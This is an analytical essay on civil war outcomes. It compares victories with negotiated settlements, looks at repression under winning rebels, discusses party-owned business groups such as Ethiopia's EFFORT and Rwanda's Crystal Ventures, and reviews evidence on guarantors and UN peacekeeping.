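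Victories also tend to come in short wars. In *Civil War Outcomes and a Durable Peace*, a 2015 paper for the German research institute IDOS, Joakim Kreutz examined 357 occasions between 1946 and 2012 when fighting between a government and rebels stopped. Peace lasted at least ten years after 61 per cent of victories and 48 per cent of peace agreements. But the victories typically came after about six months of fighting, and the agreements after almost five years. Only nine victories ended conflicts that had lasted five years or more.

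This makes the two groups hard to compare. After a six-month revolt, many rebels still have homes and jobs to return to, and most of the country may have seen no fighting. A five-year war leaves more victims, more refugees and armed groups that are much better established. Kreutz counted conflicts with as few as 25 deaths a year, including some coup attempts, so the difference in length is larger in his data than in Toft's, though Toft's settled wars still lasted more than twice as long as those that ended in victory.

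Settled wars lasted longer, which also weakens Toft's argument that settlements do not save lives. Wars that ended in settlements killed about 1.7 per cent of the population on average, compared with 0.9 per cent for those that ended in victory. But many of the deaths in settled wars came before the settlement, so the comparison can't show how many more people would have died if the fighting had continued until one side won.

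Fighting on for victory can quickly kill more people than a safer peace would save. Suppose that a renewed war would kill 100,000 people, and that the risk of one is 22 per cent after a settlement and 12 per cent after a victory. Victory then saves 10,000 lives on average, so it is worth pursuing only if the further fighting would kill fewer people than that. The limit rises to 28,000 if we use the 28-point gap from Toft's regression for a direct comparison of the two endings. A major war could kill either number of people within a year or two, and nobody can be sure in advance which side will win or when.

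Gromes and Ranft (2021), in *Preventing Civil War Recurrence*, found no advantage for victory in the 48 wars that Gromes later covered in his book. They tested the assumptions behind the claim that victory is safer and found support for only two. Ceasefires without a full agreement did worse. In the book, Gromes explains that ceasefires tend to come in conflicts that are harder to settle, attract less outside help and leave both sides able to fight. A study that combines ceasefires with full agreements will therefore make negotiation look less effective than it is.

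The results may differ partly because settlements have improved since the Cold War. In Toft's data, victories ended at least three quarters of the wars in every decade up to the 1980s, but only 41 per cent in the 1990s, when settlements ended the same share. Settlements from the 1990s had peacekeepers and foreign money behind them more often than earlier ones did. One of those earlier settlements, Sudan's in 1972, is among Toft's five failures. But Gromes and Ranft have so few renewed wars in their data that they could have missed a real difference of moderate size.

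Like Toft, a study for Britain's aid ministry, DFID, found that peace lasts longer after victories than after settlements. But it found that peace lasted longer after government victories than after rebel ones, while Toft found that rebel victories did better. The two studies used similar methods, so differences in their lists of wars probably affected the results, and neither ranking is a good basis for deciding whom to support.

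Kreutz found that new rebel groups were more common after victories than after peace agreements. He also found that where former rebels joined the government, peace was about as likely to last however the war had ended. It lasted at least five years in 22 of 30 cases after a rebel defeat and in 18 of 24 after a peace agreement. The selection problem applies to these figures too, since a winner may give posts only to opponents who no longer pose a threat.

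### Are winning rebels less repressive?

Toft's second claim is that rebel victories lead to more political freedom than other endings. Toft used the Polity index, which rates countries from −10 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic), to compare each country's score when the war began with its score up to 20 years after the war ended. After government victories, scores fell by one or two points. After rebel victories, they rose by more than one point within ten years and more than two within 20. Countries with settlements gained nearly five points at first, but after 20 years they were almost six points below where they had started.

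The 20-year figure for settlements depends on at most about seven cases, because about two thirds of Toft's 22 settlements up to 2000 date from the 1990s and the data end in 2002. The gain of nearly five points covers many more countries. Toft attributes this gain to elections that the settlements required, and argues that repression returned after foreign monitors left. Such a return is plausible, but most of the settlements in the data were too recent to show it.

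The improvement after rebel victories also started from a low base. Countries where rebels won had an average score of −5.1 when the war began, compared with −2.4 where governments won. A rise of two points brings the average after rebel victories to about −3, while a fall of one or two points brings the average after government victories to between −3.4 and −4.4. Both groups therefore ended up with fairly similar scores that were still authoritarian.

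Uganda is Toft's main example. After Yoweri Museveni's rebels took power in 1986, they gave senior posts to politicians from other parties, absorbed soldiers from the armies they had defeated and set up elected councils in every village. Between 1986 and 1997, income per head rose from 58 to 80 per cent of its level at independence. But another rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, fought in the north for about two decades. Museveni restricted other political parties until 2005, and won a seventh term in January 2026. Toft acknowledges the insurgency and the limits on democracy, but these problems make Uganda a better example of a lasting regime than of a peaceful and free country.

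Rebel victories also differ a good deal from each other. Wedgwood Young and Florea (2025), in *Rethinking rebel victory in civil war*, argue that researchers usually treat all cases of the same type of war ending as alike, which hides important variation. The Taliban in Afghanistan in 2021 and Museveni in Uganda both won as rebels, but the Taliban filled the government almost entirely with their own members and barred girls from secondary school.

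In *When Rebels Win*, Thaler attributes much of this variation to the ideas that rebels held during the war. Groups that have a political programme and want to work with the whole population tend to build up the state after they win, because they need it to change society. Others serve a narrow circle and mainly want power and money for themselves, so they neglect the state. Examining a rebel group's ideas before it wins could therefore help outsiders predict how it will govern. But a strong state can still be repressive. Thaler told UC Santa Barbara, his university, that even groups with seemingly noble aims had gone on to become more authoritarian.

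### What the losers received in Angola, Rwanda and Sri Lanka

Angola, Rwanda and Sri Lanka all tried an agreement or a ceasefire before one side won. The three winners treated the people they defeated very differently from one another.

In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA returned to war in 1992 after its leader, Jonas Savimbi, rejected the results of an election. A second agreement in 1994 brought UNITA into a unity government in 1997, but war resumed in 1998. In February 2002, government troops killed Savimbi. UNITA's commanders signed a ceasefire six weeks later, and the two sides have not fought a war since.

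This supports Wagner's argument better than a comparison between countries does, because the enemies were the same when two agreements failed and when peace lasted after a victory. But other conditions had also changed. UNITA had lost its main foreign supporters, and United Nations sanctions had made it harder for UNITA to sell diamonds. Savimbi's death also removed the man who had twice chosen war. By then the government could be fairly generous. It let UNITA keep its ministries and its 70 seats in parliament until the 2008 election, and took about 5,000 of its soldiers into the army. Most of the rest went home with small payments.

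UNITA survived as a legal party and officially won 44 per cent of the vote in 2022, although it disputed the result. But the MPLA has governed since independence in 1975 and has often used force against its critics. In 2015 the authorities arrested a group of young activists who had met to discuss a book about non-violent protest. When protests over fuel prices turned into riots in July 2025, at least 30 people died.

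In Rwanda, a power-sharing agreement signed in 1993 collapsed in April 1994, when Hutu extremists began a genocide that killed at least half a million people, mostly Tutsi. In July, the mainly Tutsi Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF) defeated the government responsible for the genocide. It then appointed a Hutu president, Pasteur Bizimungu, and a Hutu prime minister, but the RPF's military leader, Paul Kagame, held most of the power as vice-president.

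These posts proved insecure. The prime minister and the interior minister, Seth Sendashonga, left the government in 1995 after protesting about killings by the army, and gunmen murdered Sendashonga in Nairobi in 1998. Bizimungu resigned as president in 2000, and Kagame replaced him. Bizimungu then tried to found a party. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2004, and Kagame pardoned him in 2007. Kagame officially won more than 99 per cent of the vote in 2024. The RPF also controls a large business group, which gives it income that no coalition partner can cut off.

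It is hard to say how much power the RPF should have shared with its enemies, because many of them had organised a genocide. That does not explain its treatment of Hutu politicians who had opposed the killing. The RPF's victory also did not fully destroy the defeated army, which regrouped in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo). Rwanda invaded Zaire in 1996 to break up the army's bases, but the army still supported a serious insurgency in north-western Rwanda in 1997 and 1998. Rwandan forces have fought in Congo repeatedly since the invasion. A dataset that counts only deaths inside Rwanda would show the country at peace for most of this time.

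A 2002 ceasefire between Sri Lanka's government and the Tamil Tigers had broken down by 2006. The government destroyed the Tigers in May 2009 and killed almost all of their leaders. A panel appointed by the United Nations secretary-general concluded in 2011 that as many as 40,000 civilians may have died in the final months of the war. After the war, the army held more than a quarter of a million displaced Tamils in closed camps and detained about 11,000 suspected fighters for what it called rehabilitation.

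The Tigers received no share of power, and other Tamil politicians received very little. The main Tamil alliance won 30 of the 38 seats on a new council for the Northern Province in 2013, but the council had few powers, and Sri Lanka has held no provincial elections since the council's term ended in 2018. Tamils could still vote in national elections, and in 2015 many helped to defeat Mahinda Rajapaksa, the president who had won the war. His brother Gotabaya, who had run the defence ministry during the war, became president in 2019, but mass protests over an economic collapse drove him out in 2022.

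Going by Toft's averages, Rwanda, the only rebel victory of the three, should be the least repressive. Sri Lanka has instead had the most competitive politics, although its army committed atrocities to win. The country had a long history of elections before the war, and voters kept some power over the winners. Three cases are too few to overturn an average, but they suggest that a country's institutions before the victory may affect later repression as much as which side won.

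None of these winners cut military spending quickly. In 2013, eleven years after its war ended, Angola spent more on its armed forces than any other country in sub-Saharan Africa. Sri Lanka still had an army of about 200,000 in early 2023, when the government announced plans to halve it by 2030. Rwanda's official military spending fell from about 4 per cent of national income in the late 1990s to less than 1.5 per cent in the early 2010s. But United Nations investigators reported in 2001 that Rwanda's army had paid for much of its war in Congo with minerals taken from that country, so the earlier official figures are probably too low.

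Winners may keep large armies because they fear another rebellion, because soldiers would be dangerous if they lost their jobs, or because military contracts reward supporters. Spending on these armies uses money that might have rebuilt the areas where the losers live.

### Why regimes born of violent struggle last

*Beyond Patronage* (2012), by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, examines why some authoritarian governments survive crises that bring down others. They argue that jobs and money keep a ruling party together in good times, but politicians who joined for those rewards leave when the party looks likely to lose. A long violent struggle creates stronger ties. Members who have risked their lives together regard leaving as betrayal, and the leaders who won the war have the authority to impose discipline. The party's former fighters also usually command the army,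 so soldiers are more willing to use force to defend the party.

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way compared four African ruling parties that faced economic crises and growing opposition. The parties in Kenya and Zambia relied mainly on patronage and lost power after prominent members defected. Those in Zimbabwe and Mozambique, which had fought their way to power, stayed in power. This adds to Alex de Waal's account of political marketplaces by suggesting that some rulers can keep their supporters even when they can't pay the going price for loyalty.

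In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Levitsky and Way studied revolutionary regimes, which took power by force from below and then tried to transform society. About 70 per cent of them lasted at least 30 years, compared with about 20 per cent of other authoritarian regimes. Their early attempts at radical change often provoked war with enemies at home or abroad. Regimes that survived such wars emerged with united leaders, powerful and loyal armies, and few independent organisations left to oppose them.

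Most rebel movements that win civil wars do not attempt a revolution on this scale, so the 70 per cent figure does not apply to them. Violent struggle does not guarantee unity. South Sudan's ruling party had fought for more than two decades, but it split two years after independence. The party had not won the war outright, and much of its army consisted of militias that had recently fought on the other side.

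Levitsky and Way explain how long regimes last, which is different from how long bargains last. A party held together by loyalty and fear of a common enemy has less need to share power with outsiders. The unity that protects it from coups can therefore make it easier to dismiss a partner, as the RPF did with Bizimungu. That unity may fade as the generation that fought the war dies, and the winner's successors may then need allies whom the founders did not need.

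### Syria since December 2024

Syria offers a test of these arguments, though the outcome is still uncertain. In December 2024, after almost 14 years of war, an alliance of rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) overthrew Bashar al-Assad in less than two weeks. HTS had run its own administration in the north-western province of Idlib since 2017, so it had some of the experience of government that Toft considers important. Thaler cites Turkey's role in Syria as an example of how outside sponsors can make rebel victories more likely. Rebels who win with foreign help may have less need to earn support at home, which would weaken Toft's reason for expecting them to be generous.

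The new leaders dissolved Assad's army and the Baath party in January 2025, much as the American occupation had done in Iraq. In March, Assad loyalists attacked security forces on the coast, and pro-government fighters then killed large numbers of Alawites, members of Assad's religious minority. A United Nations commission found that about 1,400 people had died, mostly civilians. Fighting with Druze groups in July killed hundreds more. Many datasets on civil war count only deaths in battle, so they would not record much of this violence as a return to war.

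HTS's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, has kept most of the power as president. Under a temporary constitution, he appoints a third of parliament, and local committees chose most of the other members in October 2025. No opposition party has a guaranteed share of power.

Sharaa has offered more to opponents who still had an army. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led alliance that had fought Islamic State with American support, controlled most of the north-east when Assad fell. The SDF agreed in March 2025 to join the new state, but the two sides could not agree on how. In January 2026 Sharaa recognised Kurdish as a national language, and within days his army and allied tribes had captured most of the SDF's territory. An agreement at the end of the month allowed the SDF's remaining fighters to join the national army in their own brigades.

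This combination of force and concessions resembles what Toft recommends. The SDF's leaders accepted much less than they had demanded a year earlier, and they now depend on the government to honour terms that they have less power to enforce. Alawites had little to bargain with because they had no comparable force after Assad's army collapsed. Toft counts a war as over only after five years without violence, so Syria could not meet that standard before 2031, given the killings of 2025 and the fighting of January 2026.

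## Businesses owned by victorious rebel parties

A rebel movement that fights for years has to raise money and buy and transport supplies, so by the time it wins it may own trucks, cash and trading companies. Some winners build a business group from these assets and use the profits to support the party and its veterans. The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) in Ethiopia and Rwanda's ruling party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), both did this. The TPLF has since lost power, so its history shows what can happen to these businesses afterwards.

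### How the TPLF's war chest became a charity

The TPLF fought Ethiopia's military government, the Derg, from 1975. In 1991 it took power at the head of a coalition, although its home region, Tigray, had only about 6 per cent of the country's population. Vaughan and Gebremichael (2011), in *Rethinking business and politics in Ethiopia*, describe how its wartime assets became a group of companies:

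1. Within months of the victory, senior party members set up trading, construction and mining companies in their own names, using money and goods that the TPLF had accumulated during the war.
2. An aid organisation close to the party handed over trucks that foreign charities had donated for famine relief. These became a haulage company, TransEthiopia. A later law stopped foreign charities from running their own truck fleets on the old terms, which left TransEthiopia in a strong position to win contracts for carrying food aid.
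3. In 1994 Ethiopia banned political parties from running businesses. The following year, the shareholders gave their shares, without compensation, to a new non-profit body, the Endowment Fund for the Rehabilitation of Tigray (EFFORT).
4. EFFORT's companies borrowed heavily from state banks to expand, and some supplied uniforms and transport to the army during Ethiopia's war with Eritrea from 1998 to 2000.

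EFFORT's 25 founders each contributed 2,000 birr, or 50,000 birr in total, but the initial cash investment was apparently about 850 million birr. The money now legally belonged to a charitable fund, but the TPLF kept control of it because every board member was a senior party figure.

In 1991 and 1992, the TPLF also paid 100 million birr to the families of dead fighters. At 3,000 birr each, this would have reached about 33,000 families. The leaders decided to invest the rest. This angered many critics elsewhere in Ethiopia, who thought the money belonged to the state, and many Tigrayans, who expected a quicker reward for their sacrifices.

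### Rwanda's Crystal Ventures

The RPF founded its holding company, Tri-Star Investments, in 1995, the year after it won the war. It had raised money from Rwandan exiles during the fighting, and it faced few competitors because the genocide had destroyed much of the economy. Tri-Star, which was renamed Crystal Ventures in 2009, described a "virgin environment", according to the Wikipedia entry *Crystal Ventures*. Unlike EFFORT, the company belongs openly to the party.

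| | EFFORT | Crystal Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit endowment run by senior TPLF members | Private company owned by the RPF |
| Main sectors | Cement, engineering, textiles, medicines, transport, trade, farming, mining | Construction, building materials, engineering, consumer goods, security services |
| Size | 16 companies with $160 million in capital and $360 million in assets (2010) | About $500 million in capital (2017) |
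| Workforce | About 14,000 permanent employees and 34,000 on contract (2010) | 12,000 (2017) |
| Links to the state | Loans from state banks, army contracts | Public construction contracts |
| Main beneficiaries | Tigray's economy, veterans and fighters' families | The RPF |

The figures for Crystal Ventures are less reliable, and estimates of its value vary. Southworld's *The power of Kagame* puts it at around $1 billion.

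Vaughan and Gebremichael report that Rwanda's party companies directly subsidise the ruling party and political elite, but EFFORT's companies apparently did not. EFFORT helped the TPLF more indirectly. It paid more than 50 million birr for a building that gave a veterans' association rental income, and one of its companies helped demobilised fighters start commercial farms. It was also the largest taxpayer in Tigray.

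### The argument for central control of rents

David Booth and Frederick Golooba-Mutebi argue in *Developmental Patrimonialism?* (2012) that party ownership can help a poor country grow. They use a framework Booth developed with Tim Kelsall, which assumes that rulers in such countries will collect rents whatever donors say. In this framework, the damage depends on whether top leaders control the rents and how long they expect to stay in power.

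If ten officials can each demand bribes from a factory, together they may ruin it, because each keeps the whole of his own bribe but bears only part of the loss if the factory closes. A single owner would bear the full loss, but might still strip the factory if he expected to lose power soon. If a party could strip the factory for $100 million today or take $20 million a year in profit, leaders who expected to lose office in three years would make more by stripping it. Leaders who expected to rule for 15 years could make $300 million by keeping it open. Booth and Golooba-Mutebi think that the RPF has central control and plans for the long term, unlike South Sudan's government, which had to buy each commander's loyalty separately.

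EFFORT's cement company, Mesebo, is an example of patient investment. Construction of its factory began in 1997 and cost about 1.2 billion birr. Production started in 2000, but the plant was still losing heavily in 2003 and did not return to strong profits until about 2008. Few private investors would have built such a plant in Tigray and waited that long. In Rwanda, Tri-Star invested in the country's first mobile phone network, MTN, in 1998, when the market looked small and risky.

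Central control may also limit private looting. A party with its own income has less need to sell favours to businessmen, and its leaders have a reason to stop members from stealing from it. Vaughan and Gebremichael found no credible evidence that EFFORT had made individual party members rich. This is only weak evidence that nobody stole from it, because they did their interviews in about 15 days, held many of them with officials and politicians, and could not inspect full accounts.

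### Crowding out and secrecy

The same companies could also make money at the expense of other Ethiopians. TransEthiopia and another EFFORT company had exclusive rights to distribute Mesebo's cement, so haulage companies that might have charged less could not compete for the work. TransEthiopia reportedly charged 80 birr per 100 kilograms for transport to the capital, when the market rate was 50 to 60 birr. On 100,000 tonnes of cement, the difference would be 20 to 30 million birr.

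Private businesses also complained that EFFORT could borrow more easily than they could. EFFORT's managers replied that they faced delays too, and that one livestock company had waited more than 18 months for a loan. *Rehabilitation cast aside as Endowment Fund squabble swallows Tigray* (Endale, 2024) cites research by Tefera Negash Gebregziabher, which found that about five of the eight billion birr the state development bank lent over nearly three decades went to Tigray and EFFORT. Much of EFFORT's borrowing from state banks was never repaid. But the government sometimes acted against EFFORT's interests, for example by bringing state companies and co-operatives back into the fertiliser trade.

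Critics make similar complaints about Rwanda. Pambazuka News' *The IMF and the World Bank should say no to cronyism* claims that Crystal Ventures would collapse without government contracts and is the main deterrent to other investors. This is an opponent's opinion and would be hard to prove without the company's accounts. Gökgür's *Rwanda's Ruling Party-Owned Enterprises* (2012) calls companies that the RPF wholly or partly owns "party-statals" because the line between party and state property is unclear.

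Rwanda's economy grew by about 8 per cent a year in the decade before 2012, but this doesn't show whether the RPF's businesses helped or harmed the economy. A country recovering from genocide with a lot of foreign aid might have grown quickly without them, and nobody can count the private companies that would have started if the RPF had stayed out of business.

Secrecy makes both sides' claims hard to check. Vaughan and Gebremichael listed 16 EFFORT companies in 2011, while the count was at least 66 in a 2017 paper and 31 in Addis Fortune (2023). Some of the difference may come from sales, mergers and part-owned businesses. Several EFFORT leaders sat on the TPLF's five-member executive committee with the prime minister, Meles Zenawi, so those responsible for regulating the companies were close colleagues of those running them.

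### Losing federal office and then the companies

Protests that began in 2014 brought Abiy Ahmed, from another party in the ruling coalition, to power in 2018. Peace Research Facility's *Peace and Instability* (2026) describes how he removed Tigrayan leaders from key federal posts. In 2019 he merged three of the coalition's four main parties into the new Prosperity Party. The fourth, the TPLF, refused to join, and many of its leaders withdrew to Tigray, where they still ran the regional government.

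The TPLF also still had EFFORT, but its companies depended on banks, licences and customers outside Tigray. According to research by Jonah Wedekind, quoted by Endale, EFFORT companies lost contracts and access to their bank accounts in the run-up to the war. Another region's government took salt concessions from EFFORT's mining company. In September 2020 the federal government introduced new banknotes, which probably made it harder for the TPLF to use any cash it had hoarded.

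Tigray held its own election that month, after the federal government had postponed voting because of the pandemic. War began in November. The federal government froze EFFORT's businesses on suspicion of financing terrorism, and in September 2021 a state-owned company, Commercial Nominees, took over their management for one million birr a month. EFFORT complained that Commercial Nominees withdrew 20.8 million birr when it was due only 16 million (Mengesha and Nigussie 2023, *Tigray business empire demands audit of seized assets*). A court also found that Commercial Nominees had not accounted for rent from a building owned by TransEthiopia.

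The fighting did further damage. EFFORT's engineering company put its losses at two billion birr. The about 7,000 employees of the textile and leather companies went without pay for 20 months. An association for disabled veterans of the war against the Derg could no longer support its 30,000 members. The benefits that the TPLF had arranged for its followers therefore depended on the party's own position.

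The two sides signed a peace agreement in Pretoria, South Africa, in November 2022. The TPLF agreed to disarm its forces and accept federal authority. In return, the government agreed to restore services to Tigray and lift the party's terrorist designation. An interim administration was to run the region until elections. Eritrean troops and militias from the neighbouring Amhara region, who had fought on the government's side, were supposed to leave.

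In July 2023 a federal court ordered the return of 26 frozen enterprises, and EFFORT recovered 13 of its companies. Endale reports that control passed to Getachew Reda, the head of the interim administration, rather than returning to the TPLF's central committee. Getachew, a senior TPLF politician whom Abiy had appointed that March, wanted an audit and public accountability, while the faction led by the party's chairman, Debretsion Gebremichael, regarded EFFORT as party property. Auditors finished the audit, but a finance ministry official said Tigray's military told both factions not to publish the results.

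Endale's sources call EFFORT the main cause of the party's split, but most of them are anonymous and some clearly favoured one side. The two factions also competed for control of the regional government and disagreed about how far to co-operate with Abiy. EFFORT probably mattered because it could help pay for an army and a political organisation, especially once federal subsidies stopped.

### The TPLF and EFFORT in 2026

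General Tadesse Werede replaced Getachew in April 2025. In May the electoral board cancelled the TPLF's registration, which barred it from the national election in June 2026. Birru (2026), an analyst at the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, reports that the federal government extended the interim administration by a year in April 2026 without what the TPLF considered proper consultation. The party's leaders wanted Tadesse to refuse the extension, but he stayed on.

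The federal government was also restricting Tigray's supplies of fuel and cash. *Au Tigray, recrutements forcés et peur du retour de la guerre* (Lesdos, 2026) reports that forced recruitment accelerated from May, and that in June the TPLF announced penalties as severe as death for people who opposed mobilisation. By August Tigray's regional executive was asking the public to support a revenue-raising campaign (allAfrica, *Tigray Exec. Council Announces Reintegration Plan for Armed Groups*, 2026), which suggests that whatever EFFORT was still earning could not meet the region's needs. Local banks' reluctance to lend to Tigrayan businesses was another obstacle to the recovery of EFFORT's companies (Africa Intelligence, *Local banks reluctant to lend to Tigrayan businesses*, 2026).

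By late September the war had resumed. The TPLF seized airports in Tigray and attacked neighbouring regions, according to the AFP report *Heavy fighting, telecoms disruption as Ethiopia conflict rages* (2026). Federal police were in Mekelle, the regional capital, by 9 October, according to The Irish Times' *Ethiopia's Abiy names interim Tigray government and calls for election* (2026). The federal government then appointed a six-month caretaker administration to restore security and organise elections, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Establishes Six-Month Caretaker Administration in Tigray* (2026). Ncube's *Tigray Front Rejects 6-Month Caretaker Rule* (2026) reports that the TPLF rejected it as illegitimate. It is unclear who now controls EFFORT. If the arrangement made after Pretoria still applies, EFFORT's companies would answer to the federal government's appointees.

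### Did owning companies protect the TPLF?

EFFORT did not keep the TPLF in federal office. The party had ruled through a coalition and its control of the security services, and it lost power when its coalition partners backed Abiy. EFFORT may have helped the party hold out afterwards, since Endale's sources say that Tigrayan forces used the fund's resources during the first war. But the TPLF's experienced officers and popular support in Tigray probably mattered more, because the government had frozen much of EFFORT's money early in the war.

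The evidence that the companies became a target during the conflict is stronger than the evidence that they caused it. The Peace Research Facility traces the first war mainly to a power struggle between Abiy and the TPLF and to the disputed election. Abiy's government wanted to end party businesses, but Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, notes that it tried to bring party endowments in general under the state. The TPLF's three main coalition partners had endowments too. The main difference was that the TPLF had become the government's enemy, whereas those parties had joined the Prosperity Party. The government did not freeze their companies as suspected sources of terrorist finance.

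EFFORT's charitable status gave it little protection from a government that controlled the banks and could accuse it of financing terrorism. The courts returned many of its companies, but only after the TPLF had handed over its heavy weapons and Abiy had chosen the head of the region's administration. ZAPU also lost its farms in Zimbabwe, even though it was still in the governing coalition at the time.

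In 2011 Vaughan and Gebremichael thought Ethiopia's party-linked companies would probably last, but warned that such systems can deteriorate when a strong leader has to be replaced. Meles died in 2012, and the TPLF lost federal power in 2018. The case for centralised rents has a weakness here, because leaders invest patiently only while they feel secure. A party that fears losing office has a reason to strip its companies of assets or move the money abroad.

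The RPF has not lost power since 1994, so nobody knows how safe Crystal Ventures would be under another government. A hostile successor could give the company's public contracts to others, or confiscate it as party property without having to dispute a charity's status. Its growing business elsewhere in Africa might be harder to seize, but the RPF could still lose access to it. One of Endale's sources says that TPLF officials had been unable to use EFFORT's foreign accounts since the war.

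## Outside guarantors and peacekeepers

A small team of African Union monitors observed the Tigray People's Liberation Front hand over its heavy weapons after the 2022 peace agreement. The monitors could report violations but had no troops to stop them. Walter (1997) argues in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that deals without stronger protection usually fail because disarming leaves each side open to attack.

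A guarantor is an outside state or organisation that promises to monitor or enforce a bargain. It could protect both sides until a new government and army exist. The political scientist Anjali Dayal says that former enemies then don't have to trust each other: "you just have to trust the UN" (Ralph Bunche Institute, *How UN Peacekeeping Failures Shape Peace Processes with Anjali Dayal*, 2021).

In 1977 the Zimbabwean rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather control the army and let Ian Smith, the white prime minister, have every seat in parliament than win a majority there and leave Smith the army. The rebels signed a settlement in 1979 only after Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth troops in the country, including at the places where rebel fighters would assemble.

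### Deals with and without a guarantee

Walter (1999), in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, counted 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. The two sides negotiated seriously in 17 of them, and in eight of those they reached a settlement that ended the war for at least five years. Many of the failed talks had made substantial progress. China's Communists and Nationalists, for example, agreed on a coalition government and a merged army before they went back to war. In Walter's later count, which runs to 1992, 62 per cent of negotiations produced a signed bargain, but the parties failed to carry out almost half of these bargains.

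All six wars with an outside guarantee ended in a lasting settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. This comparison overstates the effect of guarantees, because 24 of the 35 wars had no serious negotiations and so no deal to guarantee. Among the 17 wars with negotiations, settlements lasted in all six with a guarantee and in two of the 11 without. If guarantees made no difference, a result this extreme would occur by chance about once in 440 times. The two settlements that lasted without a guarantee, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the theory fairly well, because the opposing parties had no organised armies of their own to disband.

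Walter's result depends heavily on what counts as a guarantee. Three African countries promised a force for Chad in 1979, but it did not arrive on time. Foreign troops already in Laos and Vietnam left after the agreements of 1973. Walter treats all three wars as having no guarantee, but a group deciding whether to disarm can't know whether its protector will arrive or stay. If these three count as guarantees that failed, the success rates become six out of nine with a guarantee and two out of eight without. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

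One of the six successes is also doubtful. Walter counts a 1976 agreement, backed by 30,000 Syrian troops, as the end of a war in Lebanon, but historians usually date the end of that war to 1990.

Walter thinks a guarantee is credible if the guarantor has its own interest in the country, has enough force to punish either side, and shows that it is willing to use that force, for example by placing troops where an attack would hit them. The guarantor does not have to be neutral. White Rhodesians seem to have felt safer because they thought Britain favoured them.

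Deals with strong internal protections needed less outside force. In 1972 the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, gave Sudan's southern rebels little more than his personal word, but the agreement gave southerners half the places in the army's southern command. The United States sent 14,000 troops to Lebanon in 1958 to support a deal that offered little beyond a four-member coalition cabinet. Walter (1997), in *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War*, adds that outsiders rarely stay long enough to make sure power changes hands peacefully, so former enemies also need to divide the most important government posts.

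### How peacekeepers prevent war

Since the Cold War, the usual guarantor has been a peacekeeping mission, often run by the United Nations. Some missions consist of a few unarmed observers, and others have thousands of soldiers along with police and election officials. In an interview with Legatis (2011), in *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works*, the political scientist Page Fortna describes four ways in which they help:

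- They make war more costly and peace more rewarding. In Mozambique, a UN fund paid the rebel movement Renamo to turn itself into a political party. Fortna thinks that Renamo's leaders would have looked as if they had sold out if the government had paid them.
- They reduce fear by overseeing dangerous steps such as disarmament. In Sierra Leone, peacekeepers took control of important diamond-mining areas.
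- They stop accidents from escalating. A side that suspects cheating would otherwise have to ignore it and look weak, or retaliate and risk war. Peacekeepers can investigate instead.
- They press each side to honour the political terms, so that neither finds itself shut out of politics and decides it would do better by fighting.

Walter wrote in 1997 that unarmed observers with no military backing would achieve little. Fortna later found that missions with more military strength were not necessarily more effective. In her data, war resumed after two of eight observer missions and six of 13 enforcement missions, which have a mandate to impose peace by force. But every enforcement mission went to a war with at least three factions, so these figures are weak evidence of which type works better.

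Other evidence partly supports Fortna. Among UN-led missions from 1989 to 2012, war was less likely to resume where the mission offered political, economic or legal benefits in return for compliance, whether or not it could also use force. This makes sense where both sides want the benefits of peace, but a government that expects to win a war soon may not care about losing them.

### Allowing for difficult cases

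At first sight, peacekeeping seems to make almost no difference. Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, examined 115 periods of peace during or after civil wars:

| Wars compared | War resumed without peacekeepers | War resumed with peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1944–1999 | 31 of 74 (42%) | 16 of 41 (39%) |
| After the Cold War | 9 of 21 (43%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| After the Cold War, no clear winner, UN missions only | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

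The third comparison is fairer because peacekeepers rarely go where one side has won, and peace tends to last longer after a victory. Fortna found that peacekeepers went in after 11 per cent of wars that ended in victory, about 60 per cent of those that ended with a treaty and 78 per cent of those that stopped with an informal truce. They also seldom went to countries with large armies, such as India and Nigeria, which refused them. Missions therefore tended to go to the harder cases. Even so, the 15-point gap in the last row is slightly less than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

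Fortna then estimated how long peace lasted, adjusting for the difficulty of each case, measured by factors such as how the war had ended, how many people had died and how large the government's army was. After these adjustments, she estimated that peacekeepers cut the risk of another war by more than 55 per cent. For example, a risk of 10 per cent a year would fall to about 4.5 per cent, and the chance of war within five years would fall from 41 to 21 per cent. Columbia Magazine reports that her later book, which covers 60 civil wars, puts the reduction over five years at 50 to 80 per cent.

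These estimates could still be too high. Most missions need the consent of both sides, and leaders who agree to let in foreign inspectors may already intend to keep the peace. Fortna could not measure their intentions. Her data also probably miss some ceasefires that collapsed within days with no peacekeepers there to draw attention to them, which would push the estimates down.

Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed the many studies published since then. They concluded that the link between peacekeepers and peace is strong despite well-known problems with the research, and that the more pressing questions are how, when and why peacekeeping works. Two of the three had helped establish this link in earlier work, but the field broadly shares their view. Ratner reports that scholars also agree peacekeepers reduce violence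 against civilians, often substantially.

The evidence is much weaker for non-UN operations. On average, they have had no statistically significant effect on whether peacebuilding succeeds, though they may help when they work alongside the UN. Neighbouring states often have the interest in a country that Walter considers necessary, but they may also favour one side. Uganda, for example, sent troops to defend South Sudan's president before becoming a guarantor of the country's 2018 agreement.

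### Mediation and dialogue after the signing

A guarantor can also help by keeping former enemies talking. The University of Birmingham's *Learning from Failure* reports that UN leadership of a peace process and provisions for including women after the war together reduce the probability of renewed conflict by 37 per cent. If this is a proportional reduction, a one in three risk would fall to about one in five. The estimate covers both factors together, so it doesn't show how much the UN's role contributes. The researchers think both help build coalitions of local, national and foreign supporters who can spot tensions early and adapt the deal.

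The recommendation to use mediators whom the parties regard as impartial seems to conflict with Walter's finding about Britain in Zimbabwe. Both can be right if the effect of a guarantor's bias depends on which side it favours. A guarantor that favours the side with more to fear can make that side feel safer, but one that favours the stronger side makes that fear worse.
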